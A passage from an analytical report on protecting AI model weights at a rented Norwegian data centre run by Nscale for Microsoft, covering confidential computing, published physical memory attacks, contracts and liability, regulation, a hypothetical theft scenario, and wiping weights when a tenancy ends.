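| Links between GPUs | Encrypted in eight-GPU Blackwell servers; reported but not confirmed for the full rack | Encrypted across all 72 GPUs |
| Keeping Nscale out | Possible if Microsoft uses Confidential Bare Metal | Possible |
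| Keeping Microsoft out as well | Probably only if the model owner runs the whole machine | Probably possible inside a protected virtual machine |

The last row matters to developers that sell through Azure. Nvidia also offers its protection for virtual machines, and says it hides their contents even from the company that provides the host. On Vera Rubin, Microsoft could in principle run the hypervisor without being able to read OpenAI's weights. On GB300, Microsoft's host software would probably have access to processor memory, so OpenAI would have to rely on Microsoft's promises or take over whole servers.

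Nvidia called Vera Rubin "the first rack-scale trusted execution environment", meaning a protected area that covers a whole rack. Yet ServerNews' *Google Cloud и NVIDIA запустят в ноябре инстансы на базе Vera Rubin* reports that Google will offer rack-scale protection on GB300 machines too. Nvidia may have added this protection to the older racks after making its claim, or "rack-scale" on GB300 may mean something weaker, such as checking every tray without encrypting every link. Before putting a secret model on a GB300 rack, its owner should ask for the exact list of encrypted connections.

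### What Azure offers

Azure has sold protected virtual machines with a single H100 and an AMD processor since 2024. Nvidia lists Microsoft's hypervisor, Hyper-V, as supporting a protected mode for servers with eight GPUs of the H100's generation. Microsoft therefore has experience with this technology, but on much smaller machines than those at Narvik.

Sina lists both Azure and Nscale among the cloud companies that support Nvidia's confidential computing, so the two could plausibly use it together, especially as Dell, which works with Nscale on the Microsoft contracts, is among the manufacturers due to supply it. But Sina does not name an Azure product for GB300 or Vera Rubin, or mention Narvik, and a company can "support" a feature that it has switched on for only a few customers.

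Google plans to extend the protection to its A4X Max machines, which use GB300 racks, according to Sina. In the same month, dpa-AFX's *Google Cloud, NVIDIA To Make Vera Rubin-Powered A5X Instances Generally Available* (2026) still described rack-scale protection on bare metal as a plan, so even companies that advertise the feature have only begun to introduce it.

Apple also has to protect data on machines in another company's buildings when it uses Google's data centres. Nvidia says its confidential computing will help Apple expand Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone, on Google Cloud. Apple mainly wants to protect its users' data, but the same kind of hardware check would serve a model owner at Narvik.

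Microsoft does not have to put its most sensitive models on Narvik's first racks. Rubin racks were already running in Azure by November 2026, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026), so Microsoft could serve those models elsewhere until Narvik's Rubin racks arrive. It could use Narvik's GB300 racks for published models or for customers whom a leak would harm less.

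### Attacks by someone beside the machine

In autumn 2025 three groups of academics showed that someone with physical access could defeat confidential computing on widely used server processors. Researchers at KU Leuven, Birmingham and Durham developed the Battering RAM attack. Teams from Georgia Tech and Purdue developed WireTap and, with the company Synkhronix, TEE.fail. In the table, SGX and TDX are Intel's protection systems, and SEV-SNP is AMD's.

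| Attack | Protection tested | Type of memory | Cost of equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR4 | About $50 | Read protected data on Intel machines and defeated attestation on AMD machines |
| WireTap | Intel SGX | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Extracted a machine's attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Extracted attestation keys from Intel machines and other secrets from AMD ones |

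Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind, and did not promise a fix. That position is reasonable for customers who run servers in their own locked buildings, but much less reassuring for Microsoft at Narvik, where the people it wants to keep out include the staff who repair the machines.

The results do not carry over directly to Narvik's racks. None of the three teams tested Grace or Vera. Both Nvidia chips use LPDDR5X memory, which does not fit the slots for the DDR4 and DDR5 modules in the experiments. GPU memory is even harder to reach because it shares a package with the GPU.

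But different memory is weak evidence of safety. If Grace does not encrypt its main memory, an attacker who tapped it could read the data without breaking any encryption. Vera's memory comes on removable modules, which are probably easier to tap than soldered chips. The equipment used in the published attacks costs little, so even if LPDDR5X made an attack ten or a hundred times more expensive, it would still be cheap for a thief after a leading model.

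TEE.fail also describes a risk that exists whatever memory Narvik uses. An attacker with a stolen attestation key can forge a report that makes an unprotected machine look protected. The paper shows that this could undermine Nvidia's GPU protection too, because the tenant relies on the processor's and the GPU's reports together. Suppose Microsoft serves the same model from Vera Rubin racks at Narvik and from Intel servers elsewhere, and one key decrypts the weights in both places. A thief could forge an Intel server's report and obtain that key without attacking a Vera processor.

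Microsoft can limit that damage by giving each site a different key and releasing it only to machines listed for that site. The list should use the identity that the manufacturer built into each chip, and Microsoft should keep it where Nscale cannot add entries. A forged report would then fail unless it used a stolen identity that was on the list.

Removing the drives before a tray goes for repair prevents the theft of stored weights, but it would not stop someone from extracting an attestation key if Grace or Vera proves vulnerable. Microsoft should therefore take a tray's identity off the list as soon as the tray leaves the rack. If the tray returns, it should stay off the list until Microsoft or an independent firm has inspected it for added parts.

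## Who answers for a theft of weights

Locks, passwords and attestation checks protect a model only while some company has the job of keeping them working. At Narvik, a chain of contracts assigns that job. A developer such as OpenAI would rely on Microsoft, which relies on Nscale, which relies on Nordscale, a security firm, repair contractors and equipment makers.

### Control, promise and payment

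Suppose a thief uses a known flaw in a BMC to copy an OpenAI model at Narvik. If Nscale maintains the firmware, only Nscale could have installed the fix. OpenAI's contract is with Microsoft, so any promise to keep the weights safe came from Microsoft. OpenAI would probably still bear most of the loss, because commercial contracts nearly always cap what a supplier must pay, and a leading model can be worth far more than the cap.

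The caps also shrink along the chain of contracts. The real caps are unknown, but suppose every contract at Narvik limits damages to one year's fees, a common formula. Nscale could owe Microsoft up to about $1.2 billion once the first order is complete. A security firm that charges Nscale $3 million a year would owe it no more than $3 million, even if one of the firm's guards let the thief in. An Azure customer that pays Microsoft $500,000 a year could recover at most that amount for a stolen model, however much it had spent adapting the model.

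Suppliers can narrow such gaps with back-to-back contracts, which repeat the duties of one contract in the next. In its entry on the British government's Digital Marketplace, Nscale promises back-to-back support agreements with equipment manufacturers. These should ensure that a manufacturer repairs a server as quickly as Nscale has promised its customer, but they don't show that the manufacturer would pay for stolen weights. For enhanced support, Nscale also agrees a RACI chart with the customer, which lists who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each task. Such a chart would settle who patches the BMCs at Narvik, but not who pays if weights are stolen because a patch came too late.

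A promise of compensation is also worth only what the company behind it can pay. Rijo reports that Nscale had revenue of $140.6 million in the first half of 2026 and lost $1.02 billion. A payment of $1.2 billion would be about 8.5 times that revenue. In May 2026, Nscale reorganised under a new parent company, Nscale Limited. A contract binds only the companies that sign it, so unless the parent has guaranteed the Narvik agreement, Microsoft's claim might be against a subsidiary whose GPUs are already security for a loan. It is unknown whether there is a guarantee, or insurance for such a loss.

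### What Microsoft has promised

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is its main public commitment on protecting model weights. It grew out of voluntary commitments that Microsoft and fifteen other developers made in May 2024. Microsoft tests its most advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a destructive cyberattack, and rates the risk as low, medium, high or critical. It protects the weights of models with higher ratings more strongly.

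For a high-risk model, Microsoft promises security that would stop "most cybercrime groups and insider threats". It encrypts the weights, has testers simulate thefts, and gives only core researchers and the safety and security teams access to the weights of its most capable models. It has not settled the measures for critical models, but they will probably include tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on the bandwidth between the weights and the outside world.

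Microsoft bases this on the premise that it "operates the infrastructure on which its models will be trained and deployed", which is only partly true at Narvik. The commitments are better read as applying everywhere, since Microsoft ties its measures to the risk of the model and makes no exception for rented machines, though the premise could also mean that they apply only in Microsoft's own data centres. Under the broader reading, Microsoft would have to bring Narvik up to the standard or keep high-risk models away from it. It would already be a breach if an Nscale technician could read the weights of a top model, because technicians are not on the list of people allowed access.

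Microsoft could have clarified this when it revised its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) a year later. By then it had signed its large contracts with neoclouds, but the second version's change log mentions new categories of risk and new laws, not rented sites.

The commitments also leave out many of the models that might run at Narvik. They cover Microsoft's own frontier models and other developers' models that Microsoft has retrained using more than a third of the original computing. An OpenAI model that Microsoft serves unmodified would normally fall outside them, so its protection depends on the contract between the two companies, whose security terms are unknown. Microsoft can also revise the framework by itself, provided it publishes material changes within 30 days, so a model owner who wants enforceable protection needs it in a contract.

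The European Union's rules are harder for a developer to change. Under the AI Act, a company that puts a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" on the EU market must protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. This duty is not limited to buildings the developer owns, and it applies to models sold in the EU even if the machines are in Norway, which is outside the Union.

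Microsoft and OpenAI have both signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to show that they comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the code's safety and security chapter may influence what is expected of developers worldwide. Signatories must protect a model's weights until they publish them or securely delete them, unless a model with downloadable weights is already more capable. Their options include restricting physical access to data centres, using confidential computing where appropriate, and keeping a register of every device that stores weights, which would include any server at Narvik that stores them.

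The code therefore applies to Nscale's machines only through the developer. Nscale has no obligations to the EU's AI Office under the code, which requires signatories to allocate responsibility for risks within their own organisations, but not between themselves and their suppliers. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but the fine does not compensate anyone whose weights were stolen.

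The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) deals with suppliers more directly, but it is voluntary. Under the code, a developer or system operator that uses an external provider must first assess that provider's security, and should ensure that the provider follows the code too. At Loughton, this would have led Microsoft to examine Nscale before any weights arrived.

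### RAND's five levels

Anyone promising to secure model weights first needs a more exact definition of "secure". The usual measure is the set of five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a May 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. Each level describes the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate effort |
|---|---|---|
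| SL1 | An amateur | Days, and up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A skilled professional looking for an easy target | Weeks, and up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal group, or an insider | Months, and up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state's cyber agency in its routine work | A year, and up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The same kind of agency with the theft as a top priority | Years, and up to $1 billion |

RAND is not known to have redefined its security levels since. A draft of the EU's code required at least SL3, but under the final code developers choose their own security goal, as long as it covers threats from outside criminals and insiders. METR (2025), an American organisation that evaluates AI models, has written an example safety framework that developers might adopt. One version requires at least SL3, whereas the summary of the August 2025 version calls for encryption, insider-threat measures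 and limits on unmonitored access without naming a level.

Microsoft's promise for high-risk models is close to SL3 in substance. Microsoft says it uses RAND's levels as a benchmark for "unreleased model weights", which could mean weights it has not published or models it has not yet launched. Only the first meaning would cover the secret weights at Narvik, where the models would already be in service but many of their weights would be unpublished. "Insider" is also ambiguous. Microsoft would have to count Nscale's technicians and Nordscale's contractors as insiders, because they can do what its own technicians could do elsewhere.

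The next table applies the levels to the ways of dividing control at Narvik. The ratings are judgements, not test results, and they assume that both companies work competently.

| Division of control | Plausible level | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nscale runs the lower layers; ordinary encryption | SL1 to SL2 | One stolen administrator login may be enough |
| Nscale runs the lower layers; Microsoft uses confidential computing | SL2, perhaps SL3 | A technician with equipment beside the rack |
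| Microsoft approves access to the lower layers; ordinary encryption | SL2, perhaps SL3 | A technician alone with a running server |
| Microsoft approves access and uses confidential computing, two-person repairs and outbound limits | SL3 | Two bribed people, or an unknown flaw in Nvidia's firmware |
| Microsoft owns the building and employs the staff, with the same protections | SL3, approaching SL4 | The number of people and copies involved |

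SL3 is much harder to reach than SL2 because it has to withstand attackers with much more money. An attacker with a million dollars can offer a technician many years' pay, and the equipment for the published attacks on server memory costs under $1,000. SL4 would be hard to reach at any site where a thousand builders work beside live data halls. None of these arrangements comes near SL5, which RAND thought in 2024 no developer could yet achieve without help from a government's security services. Raising Narvik to SL3 would do little to protect a model that also runs at an SL2 site in another country.

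### Contracts that other neoclouds have signed

Contracts between other neoclouds and their customers suggest what Nscale may have accepted, though they do not bind it. CoreWeave has filed agreements with US regulators, including a *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI subtitled "Bare Metal Environment". At least one leading developer has therefore accepted the form of tenancy that Microsoft most likely has at Narvik. CoreWeave redacted some terms from the public version as private and immaterial, and Nscale could do the same with the security terms in its Microsoft contracts.

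Meta has a similar agreement with CoreWeave, a *Master Services Agreement* that incorporates one exhibit on security standards and another on data protection. The security exhibit is the place to look for terms covering weights, because data protection terms mostly concern personal information, which weights generally are not. A contract can therefore have strict terms on customers' names and addresses but few on the theft of a model.

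The payment terms have a similar gap. In one of its customer agreements, CoreWeave agrees to cover third parties' claims against the customer over a security incident. If Nscale had agreed to the same term with Microsoft and a thief took OpenAI's weights, Nscale would have to cover OpenAI's claim against Microsoft, because OpenAI would be a third party. If the thief took Microsoft's own weights, no third party would be involved and Nscale would owe nothing under that term. Microsoft would then have to sue for breach of contract, and a liability cap or an exclusion of lost profits might defeat most of its claim.

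CoreWeave's undertaking also excludes incidents to the extent that the customer caused them. At Narvik, Nscale might argue that Microsoft contributed to a theft by leaving confidential computing switched off to gain 2 per cent in speed, and Microsoft could then recover less. CoreWeave also keeps control of the defence and any settlement, which a model owner may dislike if the case involves describing its secrets in court.

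Microsoft's terms for its own suppliers define an incident more broadly. One supplier agreement includes unauthorised access to confidential information that a supplier or its subcontractors store or process, as well as security weaknesses that an attacker could plausibly use, even if nobody has yet done so. Under those terms, an unpatched BMC at Narvik could itself be an incident, and a mistake by Nordscale's contractors would count as well as one by Nscale. It is unknown whether Nscale has signed similar terms, and it may well have negotiated its own.

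Microsoft also rents computing from Nebius and IREN, two other neoclouds. Any filed versions of those contracts would be a closer comparison, because Microsoft is the customer. The most valuable clause to find would be a right of audit that extends to subcontractors. Without it, Microsoft could inspect Nscale's records but might have to rely on Nordscale's account of who entered the hall. A model owner would also want a fixed deadline for reporting incidents that starts when the supplier suspects a breach, not when it confirms one.

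### Certificates and audit reports

Suppliers usually answer questions about security with a certificate, such as one for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. To earn it, a company must identify its risks, choose measures against them, and check and improve those measures, and an outside auditor must confirm that it does. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

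Such a certificate shows that a company manages security in an orderly way, not that it could stop a thief. The company chooses the scope, which may be a head office, a cloud platform or a list of sites, so a valid Nscale certificate might not cover Narvik. The company also decides which risks to accept, so a site operator that regarded customers' data as the customers' responsibility could properly gain certification without ever having considered weights. The statement of applicability is more useful, because it lists the measures the company has adopted and its reasons for leaving out others.

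A SOC 2 report, the product of an American type of audit, gives better evidence of whether the measures work. For a Type I report the auditor assesses their design on one date, and for a Type II report tests samples of them over a period, often six to twelve months. A new site has to run for some months before it can have a Type II report, so a Narvik hall that opened this autumn cannot have one yet.

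Microsoft's audit reports may not cover Nscale. An auditor can either test a supplier's security measures or "carve out" the supplier and only list what it is assumed to do. With a carve-out, a clean Azure report that includes Narvik would not cover Nscale's guards or technicians, so the model owner would also need Nscale's report. If each company's auditor assumes that the other company is responsible for the baseboard management controllers (BMCs), both reports can be clean even though neither auditor has tested the controllers.

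### Duties in law

Statutes also set minimum duties that the companies cannot remove by contract. In Britain, the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 originally covered large cloud services such as Azure, but not data centres themselves. A cloud provider had 72 hours to report to the Information Commissioner any incident with a substantial impact on its service. The government made data centres part of Britain's critical national infrastructure in September 2024, which brought official support but no new security duties.

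The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in Parliament in November 2025, was meant to close the gap. As introduced, it covered data centres with at least 1 megawatt of capacity for computing equipment, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for its own use. Loughton was to have 50 megawatts, far above either threshold. Operators would have to give a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. Many of the duties depend on further regulations, so they do not all start when the Bill becomes law. Loughton has no machines, so whether the duties apply there makes no practical difference for now.

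Norway's Electronic Communications Act, in force since January 2025, requires operators of data centres above about half a megawatt to register with the regulator, Nkom, and provide adequate security. Narvik, planned at 230 megawatts, is well above that threshold, but it is less clear whether Nscale or Nordscale is the operator answerable to Nkom.

The Digital Security Act, which followed in October 2025, applies to providers of essential services and some digital services, including cloud computing. Lawyers could disagree about whether Nscale's service at Narvik counts as cloud computing. The EU directive behind the Act defines that as flexible access to a pool of shareable resources, and whole racks rented to one customer for five years don't fit that description well. Azure fits it easily, but a large cloud company generally answers to the country of its main European office, which for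 Microsoft is Ireland.

All these laws treat confidentiality as part of security, but lawmakers wrote them mainly to keep services running, and the reporting rules reflect that. A power failure that stops Azure for a day is plainly reportable, but the copying of a model by a thief is less clearly so, because it interrupts no service. The British Bill goes some way towards covering such thefts, because its reporting rules also include an incident's effect on the security of systems.

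The EU's newer cybersecurity rules, known as NIS2, go furthest because they require cloud and data centre companies to report any incident that could expose their own trade secrets. A theft of Microsoft's weights would qualify. A theft of OpenAI's might not, because they are another company's secrets, although it could still be reportable on other grounds, such as a large financial loss to Microsoft. Norway's Act follows the older EU directive, which has no such rule.

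### A stolen login at Narvik

Suppose the arrangement at Narvik is the least favourable one, in which Nscale has kept the BMC accounts, its engineers can reach the management network from home, and Microsoft has not switched on confidential computing. An Nscale technician there enters a password on a thief's fake login page. The thief logs in, restarts one server and plants software on it. When Microsoft's systems reload the model, the software reads the weights, and the thief sends a terabyte out through the management network in a little over two hours.

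Nscale has the best chance of noticing the theft. Its records would show a login from an unfamiliar place and a restart without a work order, if anyone compares the two. Microsoft would see a server go offline for a few minutes and come back. If each of the roughly 13,000 compute trays in the first order restarts unexpectedly once a year, there would be about 36 such restarts a day, so one more would not stand out. Microsoft would probably not see the outgoing data, because in this example the management network belongs to Nscale. If the model is OpenAI's, OpenAI would see nothing.

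| Who tells whom | Deadline | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Nscale tells Microsoft | Set by their contract | The deadline, and whether a stolen login counts before anyone knows that weights are missing |
| Microsoft tells the model owner | Set by their contract | All the terms |
| The developer tells the EU's AI Office | Five days after it learns of the theft or has good reason to suspect it | Whether the stolen model falls under the code |
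| Nscale or Nordscale tells Nkom | Set by Norwegian rules | Which company is the operator, and whether a theft that interrupts nothing is reportable |
| Microsoft tells its EU cybersecurity regulator | First warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72, where NIS2 applies | Whether it applies to machines in Norway and to another company's weights |
| Microsoft tells its investors | Four business days after it decides that the theft is material | Whether it would be material to a company of Microsoft's size |
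| Microsoft tells affected Azure customers | Without undue delay, if the thief also took personal data | Whether customers' requests were within reach |

The deadlines run one after another. If Nscale spots the login on a Monday and both contracts allow 72 hours for a report, Nscale could tell Microsoft on Thursday and Microsoft could tell OpenAI on Sunday. OpenAI would then have five days, until Friday, to tell the AI Office. The AI Office could therefore learn of the theft 11 days after Nscale spotted the login, even if every company met its deadline.

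OpenAI would also struggle to write the report. Under the code, the first report has to include the chain of events that led to the theft, as far as the developer knows it. OpenAI then has to send updates at least every four weeks and, within 60 days of resolving the incident, a final report with a root cause analysis. The evidence of how the theft began is in Nscale's login records, and OpenAI has no contract with Nscale that entitles it to see them. Microsoft therefore needs a right to those records and permission to pass them on to OpenAI.

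Who bears the loss depends first on who owned the weights. If Microsoft owned them, it could claim against Nscale, up to whatever cap they agreed and as far as Nscale could pay. OpenAI would have to claim against Microsoft, which might then try to recover the money from Nscale. An Azure customer could probably claim only under Microsoft's standard terms, which cap liability. Any of them could sue the thief if the police identified one, but European trade secrets law protects only information whose holder took reasonable steps to keep it secret. A defendant would certainly cite the shared management network as evidence that the holder had not taken such steps.

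Before any of these claims can succeed, the owner has to prove that the copy came from Narvik. The same weights may be running in a dozen data centres, and a stolen file contains no record of where it was copied. The owner can prepare by giving each site a slightly different copy, with a few thousand weights changed by amounts too small to affect the model's answers. If the stolen copy turns up, the pattern of changes identifies the site, unless the thief has altered the weights enough to obscure the pattern.

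## What happens to weights and machines when a tenancy ends

When Microsoft left Loughton, it had nothing to erase because no machines had arrived. Leaving Narvik would be harder. Once racks are running there, their drives and memory will hold weights, and Nscale almost certainly owns the racks, so Microsoft could not simply take them. It would have to erase the weights and leave the machines behind, possibly during a dispute with Nscale, whose help it would need.

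### How a tenancy can end

Expiry is the most predictable way for a tenancy to end. Nscale's contracts last 5.7 years on average, according to The Energy Mag, and Microsoft's first Narvik order runs for five. If the five years start separately for each stage of delivery, the halls' terms will end one at a time, and Microsoft will be clearing some racks while it serves models from others next door. Nscale would want the cleared racks back quickly to rent to someone else. In Texas, where Microsoft turned down an option to expand, Nscale has signed the robotics company Figure and is talking to others, as Portfolio reports.

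Microsoft's Loughton tenancy was cancelled before the site opened. Microsoft had planned to lease all 50 megawatts there, according to a Financial Times report cited in Sen's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Warns It Needs More 'Financing' Amid $44.6B Anthropic Contract*. Nscale keeps the site and can offer all of it to another customer. A tenant often gives its supplier network plans and security requirements long before any machines arrive. If Microsoft did so at Loughton, it should ask for those documents back, because they could help a thief at its other sites.

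If the Narvik tenancy ends early, the most likely cause is late delivery. Nscale's active contracts were worth about $6.4 billion in November 2026, and the first Narvik order alone is worth $6.2 billion, so most of that order has presumably not started. Nscale has not disclosed how much of its contract value depends on construction milestones. If Microsoft has a right to leave over late delivery, as Anthropic may gain in West Virginia, it might use that right when some halls are running and the equipment for others is still in crates. It would then have to clear the running halls with help from the supplier whose contract it had just ended.

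A sale of Nscale would normally leave Microsoft's contract in force. The buyer would take over the building, the staff and their passwords, while Nordkraft would keep its 49 per cent of Nordscale, the joint venture that runs the site. A model owner might object to a buyer that Microsoft accepted, such as a rival AI developer or a company with close ties to a foreign government. A change-of-control clause could give Microsoft time to move the weights before the sale went through. It is unclear whether the Narvik contract has one.

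If Nscale or its Norwegian subsidiary became insolvent, a court-appointed official would take control. In Norway this is a trustee, who can usually choose whether to continue the company's contracts. The trustee would have no right to use the weights but would be in charge of the machines that held them. Departing staff are the greater danger. Technicians and guards who fear for their wages may quit within days, and some may take passwords or access badges with them while nobody is cancelling accounts.

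Lenders could also seize equipment after a missed payment, with or without a formal insolvency.

The table assumes that Nscale owns the racks, and that Microsoft holds the passwords to the lower layers and must approve any access by Nscale. If Nscale holds those passwords instead, they pass to whoever controls Nscale.

| How the tenancy ends | Who has the building | Who has the machines | Who has the administrator accounts |
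|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Nscale, with Nordscale running the site | Nscale | Microsoft until the agreed handover, then Nscale |
| Cancellation before opening | Nscale | Nscale, if any have arrived | Nscale, because Microsoft has not taken over yet |
| Termination for delay | Nscale, with Nordscale running the site | Nscale | Microsoft in the running halls, Nscale elsewhere |
| Sale of Nscale | The buyer, through Nscale | The buyer, through Nscale | Microsoft, as before |
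| Insolvency | The trustee | The trustee, subject to the lenders' claims | Microsoft, plus former staff whose access nobody has cancelled |
| Seizure by lenders | Nscale, the trustee or the building's lenders | The lenders for the GPUs, or a buyer they choose | Microsoft, for as long as its connection to the site works |

### Nscale's debts

Nscale owed $5.5 billion on 30 September 2026, forty times as much as three months earlier (Dina, 2026, *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt*). The September figure is preliminary and comes from the prospectus that Nscale amended in November. Much of the increase is probably the financing of more than $3 billion that Nscale agreed in September, which investors can convert into shares. Nvidia committed $2 billion of it.

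Most of Nscale's other large loans are delayed draw term loans. The lender commits the full sum at the start and Nscale borrows it in instalments as it buys equipment, so the lender's claim on the hardware grows as the racks arrive. One of these is the $1.4 billion GPU loan of February 2026, which Nscale is to spend on clusters in Norway, Portugal, Iceland and the UK. At the end of June Nscale's debts of every kind came to $137.4 million, so it had borrowed less than a tenth of the $1.4 billion by then. The GPU loan, the Narvik building loan, the two American loans and the convertible financing bring Nscale's announced borrowing in 2026 to more than $8 billion, some of which it has yet to draw.

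Nscale is also losing money. Its figures for the first nine months imply a third-quarter loss of about $670 million on revenue of $167 million, or roughly $4 for every dollar of revenue, down from $7 in the first half.

Nscale's campus for Anthropic still lacks financing and needs at least another $30 billion, Dina reports. According to Sen, Nscale also says it needs more financing to meet its 2027 commitments, after a large order of Nvidia chips. Raising this money may be harder than it was a year ago. In October, CoreWeave lost a quarter of its market value in a week while a measure of its credit risk reached a record, according to The Business Times.

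Nscale presents its finances more confidently. It says lenders offered more for the February loan than it wanted to borrow. In August Nscale (2026) announced that both American loans had investment-grade ratings with stable outlooks. According to ServerNews, the company also points to its record of raising money and expects to finance the Anthropic project on time.

Neither Dina nor Sen reports a going-concern warning, the formal statement that a company may not survive the next year. A company building this fast would need new capital even if everything went to plan, and prospectuses routinely warn investors about this need. Insolvency is therefore not the most likely ending at Narvik, but it is a possibility to prepare for because Microsoft's contract lasts five years and Nscale has to keep finding lenders throughout that time.

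### What the lenders could take

Nscale's announcements include its lenders and the loan amounts, but not the terms that apply after a missed payment. It is therefore unknown whether the lenders may enter the site, run it themselves or remove the racks, and whether the agreements exempt tenants' data.

Nscale announced that a group of mostly Nordic banks financed the Narvik building, whereas the investment firms PIMCO, Blue Owl and LuminArx lead the February loan for GPUs. If that loan pays for Narvik's racks, as seems likely, a default could put the hall and the machines inside it under the control of different creditors. The GPU lenders might want to sell racks that the banks would rather keep in place, since an empty data hall earns nothing.

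Lenders would usually seize individual racks only as a last resort, because used GPUs lose value quickly and Microsoft's payments are worth more than the chips. The ratings on the American loans support this. A company with Nscale's losses would be unlikely to get an investment-grade rating on its own, so the rating agencies probably relied on the customers' promises to pay. In Texas the borrower is a separate company, and lenders in such deals can often take over the borrower's shares. The racks then keep running while the borrower gets a new owner.

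Lenders who financed a project because of one customer often sign a direct agreement with that customer. The customer promises to warn them before it terminates the contract and to give them time to fix the problem. In return, Microsoft could ask, for example, for a promise that nobody will move a rack until Microsoft has wiped it. It could also ask the lenders to exclude the drives from their collateral, which would cost them little because the drives are worth far less than the GPUs.

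A lender's claim on hardware does not include any right to the software or secrets stored on it. But a lender in possession of a readable drive can copy the weights from it, and a lawsuit would come too late to keep them secret.

A model owner can learn something about these claims from public registers before the contracts become public. British companies have to register most charges, which are creditors' claims over their assets, and Norway has a public register of mortgages over machinery and other movable property. Endole's company database entry, *Nscale Global Holdings Limited*, shows that a creditor registered a charge against that company on 1 August 2025. The charge predates the Microsoft contracts, so it reveals little about Narvik, but a search for the subsidiary that owns the racks there might show who has a claim on them.

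### Clearing the machines at Narvik

Neither company has published an exit plan for Narvik. The best public baseline is Computacenter's listing of Nscale's standard cloud for British public bodies. In that service, customers can extract or destroy their data when the contract ends, with their own tools or Nscale's, at no extra cost. The listing offers three methods of sanitisation, which means making stored data unrecoverable:

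- Cryptographic erasure destroys the key and leaves the encrypted data behind.
- Secure erasure overwrites storage before another customer gets it.
- Physical destruction destroys the hardware that contains the data.

An exit from Narvik could use all three, in the following order.

1. **Stop serving.** Microsoft sends its customers' requests to other data centres. Before that it copies out anything that exists only at Narvik, such as models that customers have adapted there. It can do all of this remotely, provided it has enough spare GPUs elsewhere.

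2. **Revoke the keys.** The key broker stops sending keys to Narvik and deletes any that only Narvik used. Encrypted files at the site then become unreadable, including backups that everyone has forgotten. Nscale and its lenders cannot prevent this if the broker is outside their control. Revocation does not reach a server that is already running, because that server has the key and readable weights in its memory. It also fails if Nscale holds a copy of the key.

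3. **Erase the storage.** Microsoft can send an erase command to the drives in its own servers. It should use the command built into the drive, because ordinary overwriting can miss spare areas of a flash drive. It needs Nscale's help with dead drives, shared storage and backups. Nscale's standard service uses several data centres for disaster recovery, so a backup of a model at Narvik could be in another country.

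4. **Clear the memory.** Microsoft shuts the servers down and leaves them without power for several minutes. A quick restart is less reliable, because memory can keep some of its contents if the power never goes off. Microsoft can do this remotely if it controls the baseboard management controllers (BMCs), and otherwise Nscale has to switch off the racks.

5. **Reset the firmware.** This removes Microsoft's passwords, certificates and network settings from the roughly 32,500 controllers in the first order. It mostly protects Nscale and the next tenant, who need to know that Microsoft has left no hidden access behind. Microsoft can start the work remotely, but Nscale has to finish it by setting passwords that Microsoft does not know.

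6. **Check the inventory.** Someone has to walk through the halls and compare every tray and drive with the list from the original handover. If one tray in ten needs opening each year and half of those go away for repair, about 3,250 trays will have left the first order's racks within five years. Their drives have to be on the list too. Nscale must let Microsoft's staff or an independent firm into the building for this.

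7. **Destroy or release the hardware.** GPUs hold no weights after they lose power, so Nscale can safely keep them. Drives that held a secret model are a better candidate for destruction, but they belong to Nscale, and its lenders may have a claim on them. Microsoft could avoid an argument by agreeing a price for the drives at the start of the tenancy.

Microsoft should also copy Nscale's access records before it leaves, because a stolen model may not turn up until after Nscale has deleted them.

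If Nscale stopped cooperating, Microsoft could still redirect its customers and revoke the keys. It could also wipe its servers and switch them off, but only while its connection to Narvik worked. The worst case is that somebody cuts the connection while the servers are still running, because readable weights would then stay in memory and Microsoft could not remove them. Confidential computing would make them much harder to copy, though not impossible for someone with time, equipment and physical access to the rack.

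Microsoft can prepare for this by programming each server to shut down if it cannot reach the key broker for, say, six hours. A broken cable could then shut down the whole site, but a site without a connection cannot serve customers anyway, so the added downtime is mainly the time it takes to restart the servers and reload the models.

### Second-hand servers

Hardware from one of Microsoft's AI supercomputers has apparently reached the open market. In October 2026 a seller on eBay offered 300 racks of servers containing Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020. According to the listing, each rack has four servers with eight GPUs each, for a total of 1,200 servers and 9,600 GPUs. Another published count is 2,400 servers, and the seller's parent company has described a fleet of about 21,000 GPUs. The larger numbers probably include machines outside this listing, since the fleet has A100s with both 40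 and 80 gigabytes of memory and the listing offers only the 40-gigabyte type.

Each server contains a Longs Peak network card, which Microsoft uses in Azure, and the link to Microsoft is inferred from that component alone. It is unclear which of Microsoft's supercomputers the racks came from. There is no sign that any weights or customer data left with them, and Microsoft's rules require it to sanitise or destroy storage before equipment leaves its control.

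Narvik's GB300 racks could be for sale at a similar age, since the first contract lasts five years and the buyers of old GPUs are often companies that cannot afford new ones. If Microsoft owned the A100 servers, it could decide what to wipe and what to destroy before it sold them. At Narvik the seller would be Nscale, a trustee or a lender, and the sale might happen in a hurry. Microsoft therefore needs the right to clear each rack before it leaves the building, and that right must also bind Nscale's lenders and any future owner.
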